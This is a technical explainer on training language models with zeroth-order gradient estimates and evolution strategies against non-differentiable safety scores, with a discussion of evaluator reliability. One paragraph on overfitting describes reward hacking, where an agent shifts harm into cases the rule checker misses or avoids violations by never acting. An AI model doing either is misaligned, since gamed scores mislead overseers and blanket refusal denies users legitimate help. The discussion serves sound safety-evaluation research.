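# Training language models on non-differentiable safety objectives with zeroth-order gradient estimates

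## Safety scores that have no gradient

A language model is a program that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large set of numbers called weights determines how it behaves. Small models have about a billion weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more. Training changes the weights so that the model does better by some measure. Most training methods need the measure's derivatives, which describe how it responds to a tiny change in each weight. Zeroth-order methods use only the measure's value. They add random noise to the weights, score the altered models, and shift the weights towards the alterations that scored well.

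Zeroth-order gradient estimates are appealing for safety work because many safety judgements come only as scores. A moderation service returns a number, a human rater ticks a box, and a program checks whether a log contains a forbidden command. None of these provides a gradient for updating the model's weights.

### Weights, losses and gradients

Ordinary training starts from a loss, a single number that falls as the model improves. When a model learns from example text, the loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its weight: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size.

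The backpropagation algorithm computes this list using the chain rule of calculus, by which the derivative of a series of steps is the product of the derivatives of the individual steps. The computer runs the model forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then works back from the loss to the weights, multiplying the derivatives. One backward pass yields all the billions of entries. However, every step between the weights and the loss must have a derivative that the trainer can compute.

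Backpropagation also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold the intermediate results, the gradient and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. On one 80-gigabyte processor, they could run a model with 30 billion weights but train one with only 2.7 billion. They used a zeroth-order method mainly to save memory, which is a reason to use one even when the loss is differentiable.

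### One request, from weights to score

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two models' responses to a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while the other starts giving instructions.

In both cases the model reads the request x and computes, from its weights, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product over its tokens:

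π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An evaluator then gives the finished text y a score r(y). The evaluator can be a classifier, a human or model rater, or a rule. The chain runs from weights to token probabilities to sampled text to evaluator to score, and the derivative can disappear at three places along it.

**Sampling.** The probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, but the sampled text does not. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.30, and a small change to one weight lowers this to 0.299. If the random numbers used for sampling are held fixed, the response almost always stays the same, but occasionally it switches to a different sentence. Because there is no text halfway between a refusal and a list of steps, the score stays constant under small changes and then jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot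 guide training. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trains groups of language models that pass messages to each other, notes that the reward "cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens".

Trainers can sometimes get around this break. In *DTO*, Girard and Piccardi (2026) trained a model to rewrite stories using scores from a neural network. They gave the scorer a blend of all possible tokens in place of the chosen token. The blend is the average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside a model, weighted by the rewriting model's probabilities. Because the blend changes smoothly with those probabilities, backpropagation can run through the scorer and into the rewriting model. This method requires access to the scorer's internals, and the scorer's vocabulary must match the rewriting model's or be alignable with it. The scorer also scores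 a mixture of words that no user would ever read.

Some safety scores have no useful gradient because they come from a threshold or a rule. If an evaluator labels a response harmful when an underlying score exceeds 0.5, then responses scoring 0.10 and 0.49 are both labeled "safe". The label's slope is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at the threshold. Counts also change in jumps, which is why Girard and Piccardi could not use the standard measures of word overlap as a training loss. Lu and colleagues reward exact matches with the right answer and programs that pass their tests, and these rewards have the same problem.

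Many moderation systems are neural networks with usable gradients, but the companies that run them return only the output. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses the objective h(f(X)), where f is the language model and h is a commercial moderation service that "exposes no usable gradient". X is the prompt's embeddings and the model's weights stay fixed, but the rest of the chain is the same as in training. The service also doesn't disclose the cut-offs it uses to turn scores into flags.

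Some of these breaks are easier to remove than others. A trainer can swap a closed service for an open classifier, and can often replace a yes/no verdict with the score behind it. Sampling has to stay, because harm is a property of what the model writes. Mishra and colleagues had seven models answer about 6,000 prompts and compared the label of each prompt (malicious or not) with the label of each response. The two agreed on 50.46% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received safe answers. A score computed before the model responds would not measure what safety training is meant to change.

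A non-differentiable objective is a score with no usable derivative with respect to the model's weights. The score of a single sampled text gives no useful gradient, but the average score over all the texts the model might produce does, because it is a sum of fixed scores weighted by probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights. Policy gradient methods can therefore train the model without a derivative of the evaluator, by sampling responses and raising the log-probability of those with high rewards. A widely used version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. So a non-differentiable evaluator does not by itself require a zeroth-order method.

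Zeroth-order methods randomize the model as well as its text. They add random noise, called a perturbation, to the weights or inputs before scoring. The noise's standard deviation in each coordinate is the perturbation scale, σ, and the number of perturbed models scored for one update is the population size, N. Evolution strategies (ES) are the zeroth-order methods that average many perturbations, each weighted by its score.

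### What evaluators return

Evaluators can make both random and systematic errors. Scores for the same text can vary between occasions or between raters, and averaging reduces this random error. If evaluators are wrong in the same direction every time, collecting more scores does not help.

A moderation classifier gives the most detailed output. OpenAI's, which is free for developers, takes text or images and returns an overall flag, along with a yes/no verdict and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. The Wi-Fi answer would belong under "illicit", the category for advice on how to commit illicit acts. Continuous scores are useful for a method that works by comparison, because two responses with the same verdict can still have different scores.

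The accuracy of the scores varies widely by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier finds harmful items (recall) without flagging harmless ones (precision). A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores the share of harmful items in the test. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These tests date from the model's release in September 2024. They suggest that instructions for doing harm, a major concern in safety training, are among the harder things for this classifier to recognise, although the figures don't give an exact ranking because the random baseline can differ between categories.

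According to OpenAI, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a careful refusal might score worse than an evasive one during training. The company also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so the same text may get a different score later, and it warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

Human and model raters usually give a grade or a yes/no answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people grade responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), then counted everything from 3 upwards as harmful. This threshold makes results easy to report, but it discards the difference between a partial answer full of caveats and a complete one, so a model that moved from 5 to 3 would score the same.

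Raters can disagree even on the yes/no question. Mishra and colleagues asked two people and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whether each of 1,050 responses complied with a malicious intent. The two people agreed on 92.57% of the responses, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that at least one person marked 171 responses and both marked 93 of them. Most of their agreement was on responses that neither marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66. The model marked 163 responses and agreed with the first person more often than with the second.

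Model raters also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, three automated safety judges had pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about weapons. Averaging over prompts would not remove this kind of systematic difference.

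Judges do even worse on harder cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with human labels on responses to jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. On the plain requests, one well-known judge scored 45% for one model's responses and 58% for another's. The title overstates how badly judges do in general, because a different judge had already flagged every response in the study, which removed the easy refusals. But an optimiser also produces text selected for its score, so this condition is more relevant than it may seem.

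The third kind of evaluator is a written rule that a program checks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts coding agents (models that run commands on a computer) into 716 sandboxed software projects. In one task, the user wants to clear a single project's stale files. A safe tool moves just those files into quarantine, while a faster one deletes the cache that all projects share. The checker searches the log for task-specific forbidden commands and tool calls, and inspects what changed on the disk. If anything matches, the run counts as a violation. The output is yes or no, with no intermediate score for an agent that came close.

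Such a rule has almost no scatter, since the same log always gets the same verdict, but it misses some harm. The rules caught 4,198 of 6,015 harmful runs, or 69.8%. A language model judge found the rest, which included harm that built up over individually harmless steps and cases where the agent advised the user to run the dangerous command.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) replaces the model judge with programs that check permissions, approvals and recorded changes against a written policy. A second, separately written checker agreed with the expected result in all 1,200 reference cases. Zhu notes that these checks establish only that the code matches the specification, and no human annotators confirmed that the specification means what it should.

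### Variance and overfitting

The usual measure in safety experiments is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a response that a judge flags as harmful. This rate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If only half the flagged responses are really harmful, a reported ASR of 60% corresponds to about 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* made this correction for several attacks on one small model, and the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and needs only one flag to count as a success, so the judge's false positives inflate its reported rate.

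Whether a model can learn safely from scores like these depends on how many evaluations a useful update needs and how much work each evaluation takes. The gradient estimates have high variance because comparing two perturbed models yields one number about one random direction, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Malladi and colleagues ran 20,000 zeroth-order steps on a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 625 steps for backpropagation, though each zeroth-order step was much faster. With a safety evaluator, every perturbed model must also write responses to be scored. Testing thirty perturbed models on a hundred prompts requires 3,000 scored responses for a single update, which is practical with a program or a free classifier but impractical with human raters.

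Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a common way to train fewer numbers. They freeze the original weights and add a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and only the thin matrices change during training. For a model with 66 billion weights, the version that Malladi and colleagues describe trains 19 million numbers, about 0.03% of the total.

The other drawback is overfitting. In one of its two forms, a model fits the training prompts without becoming safer on others. This is a risk because failures are rare and vary between models. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. Only one model failed on 159 of those prompts, and all seven failed on just 18. A training set may therefore hold few prompts from which a particular model has anything to learn.

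A model can also learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. Against the rules of Hu and colleagues, an agent could in principle improve its score by shifting its harm into the 30% of cases that the rules miss. Zhu notes that a system can also avoid every violation by never acting, and therefore also measures whether the agent completes legitimate tasks. Hu and colleagues leave failed runs and needless refusals out of their main violation rate for the same reason.

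The KL divergence between a model's output distribution and the original model's is a common measure of how far such training has moved the model. For a prompt x, it is the average of log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) over responses y from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model favours responses that the original would rarely give. Because it measures only distance, it can increase both when a model learns to refuse the Wi-Fi request and when it learns to refuse everything.

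## How a gradient is estimated from scores alone

An evaluator returns one number for a whole model, but updating the model requires one for every weight. Zeroth-order methods estimate these per-weight numbers by averaging over many random directions in weight space. Below, f(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, and training should raise it. If f is a loss, the trainer subtracts the estimate instead of adding it.

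### One random direction

The most obvious way to estimate a gradient from scores is to change one weight at a time. The trainer scores the model with the weight slightly higher, then slightly lower, and divides the difference in scores by the difference between the two weight values to estimate the derivative for that weight. A model with a billion weights needs two billion evaluations for a single update.

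The alternative is to draw a list u of random numbers, one per weight, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The trainer scores just two models, θ + σu and θ − σu, and computes

g = [f(θ + σu) − f(θ − σu)] / (2σ) × u

This is the two-point estimator. The fraction is a single number, the slope of the score along u. Multiplying it by u gives a list with one entry per weight.

For smooth f, the average of g approaches the gradient as σ shrinks. When σ is small, f is almost a straight line between the two models, so its slope along u is close to u₁∂₁f + u₂∂₂f + …, where ∂₁f is the derivative with respect to the first weight and u₁ is the first entry of u. The first entry of g is this slope times u₁, or about u₁²∂₁f + u₁u₂∂₂f + …. On average, u₁² is 1 because the variance is 1, and u₁u₂ is 0 because the entries are independent. The average of the first entry of g is therefore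 close to ∂₁f, and the same argument works for every other entry.

A model with two weights illustrates the averaging. Let the derivatives of the score be 3 and 1, and let each entry of u be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which also gives mean 0 and variance 1. Along (1, 1), the score rises at a rate of 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). Along (1, −1), it rises at a rate of 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). The two opposite directions give the same estimates. The average is the gradient, (3, 1), but neither estimate equals it, and (2, −2) has the wrong sign for the second weight.

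Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, compared two ways of estimating a gradient for a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. Changing one weight at a time took 824 evaluations per update, while changing all the weights at once in a random direction took 2. After 80 updates the two methods had reached similar accuracy, the first with 65,920 evaluations and the second with 160. Spall's theory predicts similar savings in the long run for most practical problems.

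That comparison is with another method that doesn't use derivatives. Random directions do much worse against ordinary gradient descent. Nesterov (2011) proved in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that they usually need at most n times as many iterations, where n is the number of variables. For a language model n is in the billions, so it matters a great deal whether this worst case applies. The estimates are noisy in practice. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) computed two-point estimates on 16 training examples while fine-tuning a language model in *Sparse MeZO*. A step along the estimate lowered the loss on the same 16 examples about 90% of the time, but on 16 new ones only about half the time.

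### The smoothed objective

The argument so far holds only if f is nearly linear between the two models, and a score computed from generated text is not. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) have every perturbed model pick its most probable token at each step. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the score still jumps wherever a small change to the weights alters a token.

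A second derivation avoids the problem by replacing the objective. Instead of the score of one model, take the average score of all the models that the noise can reach:

f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σu)]

where E means the average over u. This is the smoothed objective. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original.

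To find its gradient, write y = θ + σu for the perturbed weights. The average is an integral over all possible y of f(y) × p(y), where p is the normal density centred on θ, proportional to exp(−‖y − θ‖² / 2σ²). Moving θ does not change the score of any particular y. It changes only how often the noise lands there. The derivative therefore acts on p, which is smooth, and leaves f alone. Differentiating the exponential multiplies p by (y − θ)/σ², which equals u/σ, so

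∇f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σu) u] / σ

This gradient exists even where f is discontinuous. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that f only needs a well-defined average under the noise, which any score between 0 and 1 has. Policy gradient methods use the same technique, with the probability of a response in place of the probability of a set of weights.

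The formula leads to a one-point estimator, which scores one perturbed model and returns f(θ + σu)u/σ. This estimator is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose every model near θ scores 0.9 and σ is 0.001. The true gradient is zero, but each estimate is 900u, so it takes a very large number of estimates for their average to get close to zero.

Subtracting a baseline solves this. Because u averages to zero, the trainer can subtract any number b that does not depend on u without changing the average:

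E[(f(θ + σu) − b) u] / σ = ∇f_σ(θ)

Setting b = f(θ), the score of the unperturbed model, makes every estimate in the example exactly zero. Saglam and Kalogerias use this form to adjust prompt embeddings against a moderation score.

The two-point estimator g also follows from the one-point formula. The noise is symmetric, so −u is as likely as u, and −f(θ − σu)u/σ has the same average as f(θ + σu)u/σ. Half their sum is g. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) gives the one-point, baseline and two-point forms, all with the same average, ∇f_σ.

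The two-point estimator is a biased estimate of ∇f unless σ goes to zero, but it is an unbiased estimate of ∇f_σ, the gradient of the smoothed objective, for any σ. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, call this the "central shift in perspective" of Nesterov's analysis. It is useful for a safety score with jumps, where ∇f is zero or undefined. The usefulness of the estimate then depends on how closely the smoothed objective matches the score that the trainer cares about.

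### A yes/no score in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and a rule returns 1 ("safe") when θ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Like any threshold rule, this rule has no slope that can be used for training.

With noise added, the perturbed model is safe when θ + σu > 0, that is, when u > −θ/σ. This has probability Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The smoothed score is therefore an S-shaped curve, and its slope is the bell curve φ(θ/σ) divided by σ.

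| Position of θ | Smoothed score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.399/σ |
| −σ | 0.159 | 0.242/σ |
| −2σ | 0.023 | 0.054/σ |
| −4σ | 0.00003 | 0.00013/σ |

At θ = −σ the unperturbed model is unsafe, and its score alone doesn't show which way to move θ. But 15.9% of the perturbed models are safe, and their values of u are all above 1 and average 1.52. Multiplying 0.159 by 1.52 gives 0.242, which is the slope in the table times σ. The estimator therefore moves θ towards the perturbations that made the model safe.

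At θ = −4σ the slope is still nonzero, but only about one perturbed model in 32,000 passes. A trainer who scored 30 models per update would see a pass in about one update in a thousand. In the rest, every score would be zero, so the estimate would be zero too. A larger σ helps because more of the perturbed models pass. If the trainer quadruples σ, the same θ is only one standard deviation below the threshold, and about one perturbed model in six passes.

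With a smooth loss, the perturbation scale σ works much like a numerical tolerance, and a smaller σ gives a more accurate estimate until rounding or evaluator noise dominates. A pass/fail score is flat on either side of the jump between fail and pass, so its gradient there is zero, and shrinking σ brings the estimate closer to zero. The perturbations therefore have to be large enough to cross the jump.

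The example extends to a model with many weights if the safe region lies on one side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the verdict, and that part has standard deviation σ however many weights there are. The smoothed score is again Φ of the distance to the boundary divided by σ, and its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because each prompt has its own boundary. The average of a hundred pass/fail verdicts changes in steps of 0.01, and the noise may reach some of the boundaries even when others are too far away.

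Smoothing also continues to provide a gradient after the model has passed. At θ = +σ the original score is already 1, but the smoothed score is 0.841 and its slope is still 0.242/σ, so training moves the model further from the threshold until nearly all the perturbed models pass too. This helps with a safety rule, since a model just inside the boundary could fail after a small change to its weights. However, it protects only against changes that resemble the noise, not against a new kind of prompt.

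The estimate also depends on the shape of the noise. If u can only be +1 or −1, the two-point estimate in this example is 1/(2σ) when θ is within σ of the threshold and zero when it is farther away. Normal noise has no such cut-off, but this makes little practical difference when θ is four standard deviations from the threshold.

### What the noise does to a smooth objective

Where f is smooth, a Taylor expansion shows how f_σ differs from it:

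f(θ + σu) ≈ f(θ) + σ u·∇f + (σ²/2) uᵀHu

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how f curves in each direction. Averaging over u removes the middle term, because u averages to zero. In the last term, products of different entries of u average to zero and squares average to one, which leaves the sum of H's diagonal entries. This sum is the trace of H:

f_σ(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace(H)

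If f is a loss, minimising f_σ therefore means minimising the loss plus a penalty on curvature. For example, a loss over a single weight might have two valleys, one sharp and one wide. The sharp valley has a minimum of 0.10 and a second derivative of 20, so with σ = 0.1 its smoothed loss is 0.10 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.20. The wide valley has a minimum of 0.15 and a second derivative of 2, so its smoothed loss is 0.16. Smoothing has made the wide valley the lower of the two. If f is a score to be raised, the same formula penalises narrow peaks.

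The penalty can be large even when σ is small, because the trace adds up the curvature over every weight. Qiu and colleagues use σ = 0.001, which makes σ²/2 equal to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A trace of 200,000 would then add 0.1 to a loss. A model with a billion weights has a trace that large if its average second derivative is only 0.0002.

There is some evidence that the effect carries over to neural networks. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Lehman and colleagues trained a network with nearly 167,000 weights, using either evolution strategies or a finite-difference estimate of the gradient at a single point. The models trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes to their weights better. However, that network is far smaller than a language model, and a model that tolerates changes to its weights does not necessarily behave well on new inputs.

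The method is biased because it estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss f_σ rather than that of f. Differentiating the expansion shows that the two gradients differ by (σ²/2) times the gradient of the trace of the Hessian, so the bias depends on third derivatives. For a quadratic loss the bias is zero, because smoothing only adds a constant and leaves the minimum where it was. The simplest case with a bias is the cubic f(θ) = θ³. Its smoothed version is θ³ + 3σ²θ, which has a slope of 3σ² at θ = 0, where the original is flat. The preference for wide valleys therefore changes the gradient only where curvature varies.

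Nesterov shows that if the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, the bias, meaning the gap between ∇f_σ and ∇f, is at most (σ/2) L (n + 3)^{3/2}. If the second derivatives also change at a rate of at most L₂, the gap is at most (σ²/6) L₂ (n + 4)². In a large model, n is in the billions, and these bounds are too loose to guide the choice of σ. Saglam and Kalogerias quote a version of the first bound for their moderation objective and note that nobody can check its conditions through a service that returns only scores. A score that jumps would violate them. The formula for ∇f_σ would still hold, but there would be no guarantee that f_σ stays close to f.

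Sarkar and colleagues give a sharper account of what happens as the number of weights d grows. In high dimensions almost every noise vector has a length close to σ√d. For σ = 0.001 and a billion weights that is about 32, even though no single weight moves by more than a few thousandths in most cases. Their theorems identify 1/√d as the critical scale:

- If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the average ES update approaches the true gradient at θ. The score may have jumps elsewhere, provided that it is smooth within some fixed distance of θ.
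- If σ is of the order of 1/√d, effects of third and higher odd derivatives remain in the update.
- If σ shrinks more slowly, there are smooth cubic functions for which the bias grows without limit.

For a billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.00003, and the σ used by Qiu and colleagues is about thirty times larger. This suggests that such training may not follow the local gradient. It doesn't establish that their training is in the third regime, because the theorems describe how σ scales as models grow and leave out constants that depend on the network. For a pass/fail safety score, following the local gradient would usually not help. As in the one-dimensional example, the score is usually flat close to θ, so the local gradient, to which the first theorem's update converges, is zero.

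### The evolution strategies update

The two-point estimator needs only one random direction. Evolution strategies average over a population of them. The version that Qiu and colleagues apply to language models repeats four steps:

1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N, each in the same way as u above.
2. Add σε_n to the weights, let the perturbed model respond to the prompts, and record its score R_n. Do this for every n from 1 to N.
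3. Normalise the scores to z-scores: z_n = (R_n − mean) / standard deviation, where both are taken over the N scores of this update.
4. Move the weights by the weighted average of the noise: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ z_n ε_n, where α is the step size.

The main experiments, on an arithmetic puzzle, used N = 30 and α = 0.0005. The computer does not have to store the noise vectors, because it can regenerate each one from a random seed.

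Suppose four perturbed models give safe responses to 62%, 58%, 70% and 50% of the prompts. The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.072, so the z-scores are 0.28, −0.28, 1.39 and −1.39. The update moves the weights strongly towards the third noise vector and strongly away from the fourth, with smaller moves towards the first and away from the second. It uses all four scores rather than adopting the best model.

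Subtracting the mean during normalisation supplies a baseline without the need to score the unperturbed model. This baseline depends slightly on the noise, because each model's own score is part of the mean, but the only effect is to multiply the average update by 1 − 1/N, which shortens it by about 3% for N = 30. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so scores of 60.2%, 59.8%, 61% and 59% in the example would have given the same z-scores and the same update.

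Dividing the scores by their standard deviation also explains a difference between two published formulas. Salimans and colleagues divide the weighted average by σ, as the gradient formula requires, while Qiu and colleagues absorb 1/σ into the step size. If the score is nearly linear over the range of the noise, its standard deviation across the population is about σ times the length of the gradient. The division therefore cancels both σ and the gradient's length, so the average update points along the gradient and has a length of about α, however steep the slope is. As a result, the updates do not shrink by themselves as the model approaches an optimum. Z-scoring also magnifies small differences in score, even when they come only from the evaluator's errors, and it is undefined when all the scores are equal.

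Saglam and Kalogerias achieve a similar result differently. They leave the scores unchanged and divide the final gradient estimate by its length, so every step is the same size.

Salimans and colleagues use each noise vector in a mirrored pair, scoring the model once with ε and once with −ε. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any constant in the score, so no baseline is needed, and also cancels the effect of curvature. In one dimension, if the unperturbed model has score f, slope a and second derivative h, then to second order the score at θ + σε is f + σaε + σ²hε²/2, and the score at θ − σε is f − σaε + σ²hε²/2. The difference is 2σaε, which does not depend on h. An estimate that compares θ + σε with the unperturbed model keeps the curvature term, which averages to zero over many draws but makes each estimate noisier. In Nesterov's bounds on the size of a single estimate, the part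 due to curvature is four times smaller for the mirrored estimate.

Pairing halves the number of directions a population can cover, so 30 scored models cover 15 directions instead of the 30 they would cover if they were independent. Pairing is therefore most useful when the baseline or the curvature accounts for much of the scatter, and less useful once z-scoring has removed the baseline. Both members of a pair should answer the same prompts. Otherwise the difference between their scores includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts, and dividing by 2σ multiplies that error by 500 when σ is 0.001.

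With **rank weighting**, a trainer discards the scores and keeps only their order. Suppose four models score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their z-scores are −0.88, −0.56, −0.24 and 1.69, so the last model dominates the gradient estimate. Evenly spaced ranks would give weights in the proportion −3, −1, 1 and 3, even if the last score were only 0.31. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking limits the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to settle in a poor local optimum early in training.

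Ranks also suit safety scores because a moderation score of 0.8 need not mean twice the harm of 0.4, and the provider may recalibrate the scale. The update stays the same as long as the order of the scores does. But a rank-based update does not estimate the gradient of the average score. A model that turns one disastrous response into a harmless one may gain no more in rank than a model that makes a trivial improvement. Ranks are also of little use when most scores are tied, as they are with pass/fail rules and few prompts.

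Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out mirrored pairs, ranks and other refinements, and still improved their models on the puzzle. So these techniques are not essential for training a language model with ES. But the puzzle has a checkable answer, so it is still unclear how much the refinements would help with a noisy safety evaluator.

### Where the estimators came from

The method comes from a statistical procedure that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz developed in 1952 to find the maximum of a function of one variable from noisy measurements. As described in *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, the procedure measures the function a small distance c above and below the current point, divides the difference by c, and takes a step proportional to the result. Both c and the step size follow a schedule fixed in advance. Julius Blum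 extended the approach to several variables in 1954 (Mokkadem and Pelletier, 2006, *A companion for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Blum stochastic approximation algorithm*).

Changing one variable at a time required more measurements as the number of variables grew. Spall's simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), published in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992), changes all the variables together and needs two measurements for each estimate, however many variables there are. Spall's formula differs from the two-point estimator above only in dividing the difference in scores by each entry of u instead of multiplying. With entries of +1 and −1, the result is identical. With normal noise, some entries are close to zero, and dividing by them can produce arbitrarily large estimates, so Spall rules normal noise out. Papers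 on language models, including that of Liu and colleagues, often use the name SPSA for the version that multiplies by normal noise.

Evolution strategies began separately, in the work of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin in the mid-1960s. Their algorithms imitated natural selection by repeatedly mutating a population of candidate solutions, keeping the best and recombining them. In 2008, Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced natural evolution strategies, which describe the population by a probability distribution and use gradient ascent to adjust the distribution and raise the average score. When the distribution is normal with a fixed width, this average is the smoothed objective, and the two lines of work lead to the same formula.

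Nesterov worked out how many evaluations the method needs, first in the 2011 paper and then in a 2017 version with Vladimir Spokoiny. The review *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that the idea behind the algorithm is much older, and Nesterov cites an earlier scheme that used random directions. That scheme had a proof that it would eventually converge, but no convergence rate and no rule for choosing its parameters. Nesterov supplied both and showed how the number of evaluations depends on the number of variables.

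Also in 2017, Salimans and colleagues used the estimator to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. With 1,440 parallel workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. The workers shared their random seeds, so each only had to send the others its score. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues applied the two-point estimator to language models with billions of weights, and two years later Qiu and colleagues did the same with a population of 30.

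## When policy gradients are enough

A moderation score has no usable gradient, but training on it does not require a zeroth-order method, because policy gradient methods routinely train on such scores. Papers on zeroth-order training nevertheless often justify it by pointing to scores that have no derivative. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that objectives such as accuracy and reward signals are non-differentiable and "lie outside the first-order pipeline", meaning training by backpropagation.

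### The gradient of an average score

For a prompt x, the model's average score is the sum over all possible responses y of each response's probability times its score:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y)

As in the derivation of the ES gradient, the derivative acts only on the probabilities, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y | x). A trainer cannot sum over all possible texts, so this has to become an average that sampling can estimate. By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced with π ∇log π:

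∇J = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

To estimate the policy gradient, the trainer samples responses, scores them, and multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability. The score r(y) is used only as a number, so it can come from a closed service, a person or a rule. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and backpropagation computes its gradient just as it does when a model trains on example text. In effect, the model trains on its own responses, each weighted by its score.

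Suppose a model has one weight θ and refuses a harmful request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.7. A refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0, so the average score is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.21. The policy gradient estimate is the score of a sampled response times the derivative of its log probability. For a refusal, that derivative is 1 − p, so the estimate is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. For compliance, the estimate is 0 because the score is 0. The model refuses 70% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the correct slope even though the evaluator returns only 0 or 1.

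*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) describes policy gradients as a combination of a zeroth-order and a first-order approach. They are zeroth-order with respect to the evaluator, because they use its scores but not its gradient, and first-order with respect to the model. The trainer must therefore be able to run a backward pass through the model, and the sampled responses must differ in score. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt, just as ES gets none when all the perturbed models tie.

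### Noise in tokens and noise in weights

Both methods smooth a jagged score by adding randomness and averaging, but they add it in different places. Salimans and colleagues set the two gradient formulas side by side. For a total score R, they amount to the following:

| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | at every token | once, in the weights |
| Estimate from one sample | R ∇log π_θ(y \| x) | R ε/σ |
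| Derivatives needed | the model's log-probabilities | none |
| Noise in the estimate grows with | response length | number of weights |

The policy gradient's noise grows with response length because ∇log π is a sum with one term per token. Salimans and colleagues treat these terms as uncorrelated, so their variances add, and a 1,000-token response gives about ten times the variance of a 100-token one. The noise vector ε in the ES formula doesn't grow with response length, but it has one entry per weight, and Tan and colleagues quote a variance factor of order D/N for D weights and N perturbations.

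The policy gradient probably varies less in language models than response length would suggest, because many tokens are nearly certain. In the refusal example, the variance of the log-probability's derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. Trainers can also reduce the variance with a second model that predicts the final score from a partial response, although Salimans and colleagues warn that this can bias the gradient.

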